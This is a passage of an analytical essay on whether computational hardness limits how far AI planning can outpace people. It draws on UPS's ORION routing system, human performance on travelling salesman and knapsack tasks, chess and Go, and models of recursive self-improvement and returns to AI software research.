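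The first version failed because the cheaper routes it found varied from day to day, ignored how the packages were arranged in the van, and left some business deliveries until late in the day. Commercial maps also put some customers in the wrong place. The second version kept each stop near its usual position in the route, and UPS corrected the maps using location data from its own vans. By 2016, 700 people were working full time on deployment, spending an average of six days preparing each route. Much of the eventual saving therefore depended on better data and a better description of the problem, which a more powerful search could not have replaced.

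UPS puts the cost of ORION at $295 million, although a summary from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, gives $250 million. The system had saved $320 million by December 2015. UPS expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year once every driver used it, mostly by cutting 100 million miles of driving. A UPS analysis group that reported to the chief financial officer and had no stake in the project verified the savings. That is a stronger check than company figures usually get, but it is still an internal one.

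The estimates are at least consistent with one another. Saving 100 million miles a year works out to about seven miles per driver per working day. SupplyChainBrain (2013) reports a UPS estimate that cutting one mile per driver per day saves up to $50 million a year, so the total saving would be up to about $360 million a year. A later report in Business Review also gives a saving of about 100 million miles a year.

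Whether this reward is slight depends on whether it is compared with revenue or profit. The expected saving, before tax, is 0.5 to 0.7 percent of UPS's 2015 revenue of $58 billion, but 6 to 8 percent of its net profit of $4.8 billion. This fits Gwern's argument that a shipping company could gain a major advantage by removing the last 1 or 2 percent of inefficiency from its plans, because profit margins in the industry are only a few percent. The fourth step of the intractability argument therefore looks reasonable if rewards mean revenue, but much weaker if they mean profit.

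ORION optimized each driver's route, but UPS kept its existing procedure for assigning packages to vans. A system that planned both together might save more, even if every individual route were already optimal.

### How small edges add up

The fifth step fails if small advantages accumulate. In Gwern's chess example, which ignores draws, a player with a 94 percent chance of winning each game has about a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match, because the player would have to lose three games to lose the match. A player who wins only 55 percent of games wins about 59 percent of five-game matches, 84 percent of 101-game matches and 99.9 percent of 1,001-game matches.

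Long plans magnify small differences in reliability in a similar way if every step must succeed, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

| Chance that one step succeeds | Plan with 50 steps | Plan with 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% |

A planner whose success rate per step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent would hardly notice the difference on any single step. Over a 500-step plan, though, the chance of completing every step rises from almost zero to better than even.

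Gwern makes a related point about results that depend on several factors multiplied together, as scientific output might depend on motivation, intelligence and creativity. Someone who is 10 percent better on each of seven such factors achieves nearly twice as much. Small differences in growth rate also compound, so a company that grows by 6 percent a year instead of 5 is about 60 percent larger after 50 years than it would have been.

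ORION's savings recur every year, but they don't compound unless UPS invests them in something that brings further gains. A 0.7 percent saving that recurs for 20 years is still 0.7 percent of each year's costs. If Google found a new 0.7 percent improvement every year, its data centres would do about 15 percent more work after 20 years with the same machines. The UPS and Google records show recurring gains but offer little evidence about how often such gains compound.

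### When small edges stay small

Many payoffs are limited by how much of the whole process the improved part accounts for. AlphaEvolve made an important part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, but total training time fell by only 1 percent. This suggests that the part accounted for about 5 percent of training time, and that even making it infinitely fast would save no more than that.

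Demand for better results can also run out. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov, and fell after he lost. Better chess was still possible, but few people wanted to pay for it. Likewise, if a farmer harvests early only when frost is likely, a temperature forecast that is a third of a degree more accurate doesn't change the decision on most nights.

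In a competitive industry, an advantage from better software may not last. If every carrier adopts software as good as ORION, customers may receive most of the savings through lower prices. Each carrier would then have to keep improving just to hold its position, and none would pull far ahead.

The arithmetic of long plans and matches also depends on errors being independent. If all 500 steps of a plan rest on one assumption that is right 99 percent of the time, and nothing else can go wrong, the whole plan succeeds 99 percent of the time. Making the assumption right 99.9 percent of the time raises the plan's success rate only to 99.9 percent. Similarly, if 6 percent of opponents know a trick that always beats the stronger chess player and the others always lose, that player wins 94 percent of matches, however long they are.

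A planner can also make up for lower reliability by noticing mistakes and trying again. A planner who gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and can make one independent second attempt at any failed step, gets through a step 99.99 percent of the time and completes a 500-step plan 95 percent of the time. A planner who gets 99.9 percent of steps right but never checks completes the plan less often. Second attempts help much less if they repeat the original mistake, as those of language models often do.

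## People and machines compared on the same hard problems

How much a small advantage is worth depends on the competition, and a planning AI system would at first compete with people. Hardness results apply to both. If P ≠ NP, no computer can solve every travelling salesman problem in polynomial time, and neither can a brain, unless brains can do something that computers can't. We can check whether this shared limit keeps either from getting far ahead of the other, because psychologists have tested people on some of the problems that solvers handle.

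### Drawing short tours by eye

In *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, MacGregor and Ormerod (1996) asked people to find the shortest round trip through 10 or 20 points on a map. On average, the participants' tours were shorter than 99.9 percent of random ones. In *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem*, MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (2000) compared these tours with ones produced by simple heuristics. The table shows how much longer each tour was than the shortest possible one.

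| | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Best person on each map | 0% | 1.5% |
| Going to the nearest unvisited point (average) | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| Cheapest insertion | 0.9% | 4.1% |

Cheapest insertion starts with a loop around the outermost points, like a rubber band stretched around pegs, and keeps adding whichever remaining point lengthens the loop least. The average person did worse than cheapest insertion at both problem sizes, although according to the abstract of the 1996 paper, people's tours were an order of magnitude better than those of three well-known heuristics.

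Dry, Lee and colleagues, in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, tested 40 people on maps of up to 120 cities. Beyond 70 cities, the average tour levelled off at about 11 percent longer than the best tour found by a heuristic. The true gap may be slightly larger, because the heuristic may have missed the shortest tour. Each extra city added only about 1.7 seconds, so a map with 120 cities and some 10^196 possible tours took about three and a half minutes. Best (2005), in *A Model of Fast Human Performance on a Computationally Hard Problem*, found that people's tours of 30 random cities were 5 percent longer than the optimum and did not improve significantly with practice.

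People seem to plan a tour by dividing the map into groups of nearby points and visiting one group after another. They clearly don't search through the possible tours. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025), participants marked clusters on a map and also drew a tour of it. On 52 percent of trials, the tour followed the participant's own clusters perfectly.

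This skill depends on the map being flat. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, coloured the cities on 50-city maps and added a penalty for travelling between cities of different colours. People's errors then ranged from 3 to 32 percent. Some switched colour only twice, the minimum for a round trip, while one person averaged 22 switches. For a solver that reads distances from a table, the penalty only changes some of the distances.

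Programs can find the shortest tour of 120 cities, and prove that it is the shortest, within seconds. That tour is only about 10 percent shorter than the average person's. On ordinary maps, people already come so close to the optimum that no rival can find a much shorter tour, though a program can find one far faster.

### Packing a knapsack in four minutes

Drawing a tour relies heavily on vision, but the task in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Murawski and Bossaerts, 2016) relies on arithmetic. Twenty people had up to four minutes to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, choosing from a list of 10 or 12. They found the best set in 37 percent of attempts, but their sets were worth 97.4 percent of the best value on average, compared with 85.3 percent for a knapsack filled at random.

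A computer can check all 4,096 subsets of 12 items in a fraction of a second and find the best one every time. It would therefore find the best subset nearly three times as often as the participants did, but its choices would be worth less than 3 percent more. These instances are too small for the knapsack problem's NP-hardness to affect the comparison.

People's success rate ranged from 3 to 74 percent, depending on the instance. A simple rule is to add items in descending order of value per kilogram. On easy instances, this rule alone gives the best set. On harder ones, a planner must find one or more of the right items by trial and error before the rule can complete the set. Murawski and Bossaerts measured difficulty by the number of items that must be found this way, and people succeeded less often as that number rose.

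People gained little from extra effort. The average value of their sets stopped rising early in each attempt, but they kept searching. Those who found the best set seemed not to realise it. *Not so smart?*, a 2023 study that used the same eight instances, found that "smart" drugs made people put more effort into the task but lowered the quality of that effort.

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested whether one measure of hardness works for several problems. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about tours of 20 cities, 3-SAT formulas with five variables, or knapsacks with six items. They were right 83 to 87 percent of the time, but the researchers had chosen the sizes and time limits of the tour and 3-SAT tasks to produce about that accuracy.

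People's accuracy varied between instances of the same size. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest for computer solvers near the threshold between mostly solvable and mostly unsolvable, and the other two problems have similar thresholds. People made more mistakes near the threshold in all three tasks, and also spent more time there on tours and formulas. The same instances therefore tend to be hard for people and computers, which supports the idea of a shared limit, though the two may reach it at different problem sizes.

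### Tractable cognition

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has proposed a constraint on theories of the mind, the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that people can compute only what is tractable for the inputs they actually face. If a theory implies that people choose the best possible plan, and finding that plan is intractable, the theory must be wrong or leave out some restriction on the plans or situations involved.

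Van Rooij prefers to define "tractable" as fixed-parameter tractable, so only some feature k of the input has to stay small. For example, k might be the number of knapsack items that a planner has to find by trial and error.

The thesis also applies to machines, but a computer may be able to handle values of k that are too large for a person. Suppose that a method takes 2^k × n steps and there are 1,000 items. In a day, a person who takes one step a second could handle k up to 6, while a computer that takes a billion steps a second could handle k up to 36. Both can solve only tractable problems, but many that are practical for the computer would take the person far too long.

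The review *Uncertainty and computational complexity* calls the effect of complexity on human decisions basically an open empirical question, because nobody has a formal description of how the brain computes. The knapsack results fit the thesis, but they come from small puzzles with explicit rules, so they don't show how people handle an open-ended plan, where part of the skill is deciding which possibilities to ignore.

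### What a billion times more steps buys

The same assumption, one step a second for a person and a billion for a computer, shows what speed alone is worth. If both use a method that needs 1.3^n steps, the computer can handle about 79 more variables, however long they work. If the method needs n^2 steps, the computer can handle inputs about 32,000 times larger. These are the largest sizes each can handle in an hour:

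| Steps needed | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3^n | 31 | 110 |
| 1.1^n | 85 | 303 |
| n^2 | 60 | 1.9 million |

Even in the top row, the kind of case the intractability argument relies on, the computer solves problems three and a half times as large as a person can, because people start from such small sizes. The extra 79 variables would be a slight gain only for someone who could already handle hundreds. The better method in the second row raises the person's limit from 31 to 85, a gain of 54 variables, which is about two-thirds of what the billionfold speedup adds.

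The gap in satisfiability is far wider than it appears in the table. Franco and colleagues' participants averaged a minute on formulas with five variables, while solvers handle industrial formulas with millions. Much of that difference comes from clause learning, which depends on memory as well as speed because the solver must store the conditions it learns and apply them later.

The standard table-based method solves small knapsack problems quickly, but Murawski and Bossaerts calculate that it would need about 109 bits of memory for one of their 10-item instances. That is only 14 bytes, yet many times more than people can hold in mind. As they expected, the number of bits an instance required did not significantly predict people's success, which suggests that people weren't using the method.

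People and machines also accumulate experience differently. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens a year. At that rate, the worker would need 500,000 years to take in a trillion tokens, a plausible amount of training data for an AI system. (Their essay gives five million years, which seems to be a slip.) Once a system has learned something, its owner can copy the system. Gwern contrasts a Go champion, who emerges from millions of children after 15 or more years of training, with a program that anyone can install on another computer.

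Copies of a model can also divide a problem among themselves and share what each one finds. A team of people can do this too, but they have to explain their findings in speech or writing, and they may not trust one another. This advantage is limited because the copies tend to make the same mistakes and some plans don't divide neatly into parts. None of these advantages requires a method that is faster in the worst case.

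### Human error in chess and Go

Chess players have had centuries to improve their heuristics, and they still make frequent mistakes. In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used a chess engine to estimate how much each move by a world champion in title matches had worsened his position. José Raúl Capablanca was the most accurate, but even he lost an average of about a tenth of a pawn per move. At that rate, a player loses the equivalent of four pawns in 40 moves and can survive only if the opponent errs too. The engine was probably weaker than the champions, so some of these apparent errors may have been good moves.

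A chess app on a phone can now play at grandmaster level, according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. LeelaQueenOdds, a version of Leela Chess Zero that starts each game without its queen, wins most of its games against people, including strong players. Stockfish does worse with the same handicap, although it is at least as strong in ordinary games. A program that is far behind has to create positions where people are likely to make mistakes, which is a different skill from finding the best move against a perfect opponent.

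Professional Go players had been missing heuristics they were able to learn. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of these moves changed little for decades, then rose after 2016, when AlphaGo, DeepMind's first superhuman Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had tried before. Go had not become easier, so its hardness can't have been what kept earlier professionals at their level. Today's professionals have learned only part of what the programs found, however, and still lose to them.

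These results illustrate Aaronson's reply that machines' heuristics need only be better than people's, not perfect. He points out that P ≠ NP would probably limit brains as much as computers, but that it implies nothing about the differences between them.

This objection is right that a shared limit doesn't imply equality, but it doesn't establish that much better heuristics exist for the tasks that matter most. Heuristics for finding short tours on a flat map can be improved only a little. Those for Go could be improved a lot, but professionals discovered this only when a program used better ones.

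A planner may also be able to avoid the hard problem. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory sets no practical bound on AI or people, because either can exploit regularities in a particular instance or find a way around it. One commenter objected that intelligence must eventually come down to trying possibilities, whose number explodes. The author replied that engineers design processors even though trying designs at random would never produce one, and called this weak evidence. Engineers' successes show that a problem with a huge number of possibilities can still be tractable, but they don't show how many good designs engineers have failed to find.

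### Strategy over years

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect AI systems to surpass people in many technical fields but doubt that these systems will have a large advantage in long-term strategy, such as running a company or a country. Their doubt is based on unpredictability, not NP-hardness. They argue that beyond some time horizon, even the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb.

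Forecast errors can grow in a way that leads to arithmetic much like that of exponential search. If the errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days.

Barak and Edelman also object to comparing AI systems with unaided people. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. Both have excellent engineering, so the second firm can pull ahead only through strategy, which is where Barak and Edelman think extra intelligence helps least. People could also check an AI adviser's proposals, since checking a plan is usually easier than finding one. An AI chief executive with an intricate long-term strategy would need its board to trust it blindly.

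Their evidence about human leaders is weak. They cite Swedish military enlistment tests, in which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. If processing information were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average. But the test is scored from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so no one can score more than two standard deviations above average. Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of their companies, from 5.8 at the smallest to 6.7 at the largest. We can also learn little from differences among people about a system far outside the human range.

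They also argued that reinforcement learning would struggle outside games. If every step of a task carries some risk of a dead end, the chance that a system in training ever reaches the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. But developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models that complete software tasks lasting many hours. Those tasks still take much less time than carrying out a business strategy, and tests can usually check the result.

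The unpredictability argument itself faces stronger objections. Planners don't have to predict what they can control. Nobody can forecast rain a month ahead, but a builder can put a roof over the site. A company that can't predict demand can shorten its delivery times so that it depends less on forecasts. Some long-term quantities are also far from chaotic. A firm that steadily acquires money, equipment and knowledge will be better placed in most futures. In a contest, a small lead in foresight may be enough. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy can choose when to attack.

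Whether AI tools would keep people competitive depends on what people still contribute. According to MacGregor and colleagues, Patrick Krolak and two colleagues found in 1971 that people working with a computer produced travelling salesman tours at least as short as the computer's own, and often shorter. Teams of people and engines also beat engines alone at chess during the 1990s and 2000s. Barak and Edelman suggest in a footnote that the human in such a team would now be superfluous, and Gwern makes the same point about Go as of 2018. Barak and Edelman could reply that chess has a clear goal and a short horizon, whereas people might still contribute judgement about what a company should aim for.

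People can also slow a team down. If they do a tenth of the work at their usual speed and AI tools do the rest instantly, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. A fully automated rival doesn't have this limit, which matters in trading or cyberattacks but hardly at all in a project that spends years waiting for planning permission. The human-led team also needs tools that reliably serve its interests. If it can't tell whether they do, having the same software as its rival gives it little protection.

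Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that few real tasks leave as much room to improve on human performance as chess does. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If most of the error in election forecasts comes from events that nobody could foresee, a superintelligence's forecasts would have most of that error too.

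That may well be right about elections, but each task needs its own argument. Before 2026, few people would have guessed how many open mathematical problems a few hours of search could solve. Even a system that forecasts only as well as a good team, but does so for thousands of decisions a day at little cost, would give its owner an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure.

### When a shared limit closes the gap

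A machine's lead over people can't exceed the gap between human performance and the best possible result. A careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could only draw against one. Machines also have no lead on problems that are too hard for both people and machines. If a cipher is as strong as its designers intend, neither a person nor a supercomputer can read the message without the key, despite the supercomputer's extra speed.

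A problem's hardness can limit both people and machines and still leave a large gap between them. Chess performance has a limit too, but people turned out to be far below it. Concluding that machines can do no better than people on a hard problem therefore requires an estimate of how close people are to the limit. For traveling salesman and knapsack problems, solvers can compute the optimum, so people's results can be compared with it. Nobody can compute the optimum for strategy in business or politics, so people's performance there may be close to it or far below.

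## Whether designing a more intelligent system is itself intractable

If machines can keep improving their own methods, it matters less how close people are to the limit on some task. I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could design a more capable successor. How far this process could go depends on how quickly the design problem gets harder.

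Some parts of designing a more intelligent system are NP-hard in general form. Laying out a chip and allocating a program's memory, for example, involve versions of the graph colouring or travelling salesman problems. But engineers already handle these tasks with heuristics, and a developer only needs to improve on the current system, not find the best possible one. The hardness of these parts therefore doesn't determine how much harder each improvement is than the last.

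### Naam's model of self-improvement

In the original version of his 2014 post, which Gwern quotes, Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could then design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The 70 percent figure was a mistake, apparently from dividing by the square root of 2 instead of multiplying by it. In a corrected version, Naam says the successor would be 40 percent more intelligent than its designer and the next one 19 percent more, with smaller gains after that, "topping out at an overall doubling".

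Suppose intelligence means the ability to do AI research, and a human team with an intelligence of 1 can design an AI with an intelligence of 2. If the difficulty of designing an AI grows as the square of its intelligence, this takes 4 units of work. An AI of intelligence I does I times as much work as the human team in the same time, so it can design a successor of intelligence √(4I). The sequence runs 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and never passes 4. With exponential difficulty the ceiling is about 3.1, and with linear difficulty each AI is twice as intelligent as its designer, without limit. After a reader plotted curves of this kind, Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway increase in intelligence.

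The ceiling depends on Naam's unstated assumption that each AI designs its successor from scratch. An AI of intelligence 4 uses all 16 of its units of work to design a mind as good as its own, although, as Gwern points out, it could simply copy itself. If it built on the existing design instead, its 16 units would add to the 16 already used, and the successor would have an intelligence of √32, or about 5.7. Each later generation would add a little less than 2, so progress would be steady rather than explosive, but it would have no ceiling.

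Gwern's main objection is that the model also assumes fixed resources. Naam's curves account for better hardware that an AI designs for itself, but not for hardware that would have arrived anyway, and every generation has the same budget. If each generation had a hundred times as much computation, the ceiling would rise from 4 to 400 under quadratic difficulty, but only from 3.1 to 8.8 under exponential difficulty. Naam's conclusion is therefore much more robust if difficulty is exponential, but his only reason for thinking it is exponential is an analogy with problems such as the travelling salesman.

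Gwern also rejects Naam's use of "escape velocity" as the test for success. Neither Good nor the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, required intelligence to grow forever. Even in Naam's corrected example, the process ends with an AI four times as capable as the whole organisation that started it. Gwern compares this with animal brains. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse without seeming 11 times as intelligent, yet humans, with 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have transformed the planet. Neuron counts are a crude measure, but the example shows that returns can diminish on one scale while the consequences are still very large.

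Naam also cites the chip maker Intel, whose tens of thousands of employees use computers to design better processors, which then run better design software. Even so, the time between doublings of computing power stayed roughly constant. But faster chips did not make Intel's engineers think faster. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if the engineers were themselves programs, so that faster computers did speed up their thinking. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so computing power would become infinite after four years. This assumes that later doublings need no more research than earlier ones, but in practice they have needed more and more.

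### When growth speeds up, holds steady or fades

The outcome depends on which grows faster, the research that each doubling needs or the capacity to do research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard equation from economics to compare them. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given computer, and E the research effort. Then

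growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

where θ is a constant, λ measures how much is gained by adding researchers at any one time, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. In the long run, doubling research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and that twice as many researchers do twice as much work.

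| Returns to research, r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.83 | 15% longer | 21 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 1,023 years |

When r is 2, each doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but the AI systems can do twice as much, so each doubling takes less time. When r is 1, the research needed and the capacity to do it both double. When r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the one before. This is Naam's quadratic difficulty, with each generation building on the last. In the third row, growth fades but still brings a thousandfold improvement within a few decades.

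In the first row, efficiency would become infinite after about 3.4 years, which no real process could do. Ord gives one reason in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026). Designing, training and testing a new system takes time, and growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if this "generation time" shrinks towards zero. If it can't fall below, say, a month, growth may still be faster than exponential, but only while better designs remain to be found. Limits on hardware, algorithms or training data might stop it earlier. Ord adds that progress needn't be explosive to be dangerous, because AI that made research ten times faster would compress a decade of progress into a year.

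### A theorem about learning human behaviour

In these growth models, difficulty is a quantity to measure. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to prove that the difficulty is prohibitive. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it.

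The engineer works under generous conditions. The examples contain no errors, the engineer can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. The engineer needs only a modest chance of finding one, and the program has to choose human-like behaviour only slightly more often than random choice would, by at least 1/n^d, where n is the length of a situation's description and d is any fixed number.

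The paper's "Ingenia Theorem" says that this task is intractable. The proof uses a puzzle about strings of zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is intractable, given standard assumptions. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. It would also solve the puzzle:

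1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the learning method on them.
2. Test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat both steps several times.
3. If any of the programs clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If none does, there almost certainly isn't one.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that fail to match human behaviour in exponentially many situations.

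Guerzhoy (2024) identifies a gap in this argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The proof requires a learning method that works on every collection of examples that a computer can generate efficiently, including labels scrambled by a cipher. Human behaviour is only one source of examples, and it is highly structured. People's chess moves, for instance, nearly always follow the rules. If the theorem covers all possible sources, it shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s. As a claim about human behaviour, the proof is incomplete, because nobody has shown that Hirahara's hard cases occur there.

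Guerzhoy applies the proof to image classification, replacing situations with photographs and behaviours with labels. The same steps would then show that computers can't learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, although they have done so since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which a program can do by averaging pixel brightness.

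Van Rooij's own tractable cognition thesis points to the same gap. The thesis concerns only the inputs that people actually face, and a system that learns only from human behaviour also faces restricted inputs.

Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically and ruling out learning methods whose built-in tendencies suit that behaviour, as those of some neural networks suit photographs. One possible repair uses the fact that people can encrypt messages by hand, which makes some human behaviour unpredictable without the key. But Guerzhoy doubts that a failure to predict such behaviour would be interesting. He claims only that it remains an open question whether learning human-like behaviour is tractable.

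The theorem's standard for success is also so low that language models seem to meet it. A model's reply to a question is usually sensible, whereas a random string of characters almost never is. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that this performance can't scale to situations of real-world complexity, but they have no proof that covers human behaviour, so this is a prediction to be tested. A more capable system also needn't resemble a person. Stockfish became better at chess than every human player without imitating how people play.

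### Who has to supply the evidence

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion on the premise that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This premise is false if the difficulty of designing a system grows quadratically with its intelligence.

The singularity hypothesis is that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom fail to overcome the case for scepticism about it. He calls the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis "implausible" in the 2022 working paper but "undersupported" in a later version, which is a weaker charge because an undersupported assumption may still be true. Critics of the intractability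 argument need only a much weaker claim than the singularity hypothesis, since a system could improve slowly, or by much less than orders of magnitude, and still plan far better than people do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of the intelligence explosion, took the other side in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He treats the main question as quantitative, asking whether a system can keep getting good returns from reinvesting its cognitive gains in further improvements. According to a summary in *New report*, he thinks the process needs far less than Good's starting point, a machine that surpasses people at everything. He also expects a smarter-than-human system to look for gaps in people's knowledge and exploit them, which would make any forecast based on known limits less reliable. That may be true, but it's hard to test. His proposal to state each theory as a formal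 model and compare it with the historical record is more useful here, because it lets evidence rule some theories out.

### Measured returns to software research

Epoch AI's best data are for chess. Stockfish's developers measure how much each change to the program improves its play, and Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play as much. It measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran, and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Growth would therefore probably fade, although the data don't rule out an r above 1.

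Epoch AI's central estimates of r were all above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning, satisfiability solvers and linear programming, but none differs significantly from 1. These estimates are much weaker evidence because each relies on a single average rate of progress and measures effort by the number of publishing authors. For the US economy as a whole, estimates of r are only about 0.25 to 0.32.

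In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Epoch AI writers Ho and Whitfill made another estimate of r, using OpenAI's growth after ChatGPT's release. Their figures imply that OpenAI's spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while AI software became about three times as efficient each year. If computation counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, which makes r about 0.96.

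But AI researchers also need computers to run experiments. If AI systems multiplied the labour while the stock of computers stayed fixed, only a third of the research input would grow with efficiency. Under this assumption, Ho and Whitfill divide r by three, which gives about 0.32 and puts all of their estimates below 1. However, OpenAI also uses ideas from academic research, where effort has probably grown more slowly, so counting that research would raise r.

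The result also depends heavily on how fast software has improved. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. With Ho and Whitfill's other numbers unchanged, that would raise r to about 1.6, or about 0.5 after dividing by three. Whether computation for experiments is a bottleneck therefore matters at least as much as how fast software improves.

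These figures count against exponential difficulty, at least if we measure progress as efficiency. If the research needed grew exponentially with efficiency, effort that roughly triples every year would add only a fixed amount to efficiency each year, but efficiency has been multiplying. Intelligence may behave differently. If each equal step in intelligence requires ten times as much effective computation, a threefold annual gain in efficiency brings only about one step every two years. Ord warns that the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another, and researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence.

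### AI-led research in 2026

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. It shows that AI is doing much more of the research, but not how much additional progress resulted. Leading existing projects may also be easier than having new ideas, and in Epoch AI's test that autumn, models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

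Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and Kaplan said that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders often attribute to algorithmic progress whatever improvement extra compute doesn't explain. If they overestimated the compute, they probably underestimated algorithmic progress, and therefore r. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports Ho and Whitfill's lower figures.

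Past progress may also be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve on existing computers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a few changes that help more at larger scales. Those changes would bring less progress if the largest training runs stopped growing.

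*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of fixed resources that Gwern criticised in Naam's model. In its model, AI speeds up several kinds of research at once, and higher economic output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of work in other sectors produces explosive growth within six years. This result still requires the feedback loops to be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) had already argued from empirical evidence that feedback within AI research could overcome them.

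None of this evidence settles whether r would stay above or below 1 if AI did all the research. Ord points out that returns measured over a limited period can't settle it without strong assumptions, because returns may change as systems improve. Most of the models also concern AI systems that become cheaper and more numerous, not more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, might have little effect on the world.

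Ho and Whitfill propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and counting the useful innovations each group finds. This would show how far additional thinking can replace experiments. Checking that the innovations still work in the largest models would require a full-scale training run, which few organisations can afford.
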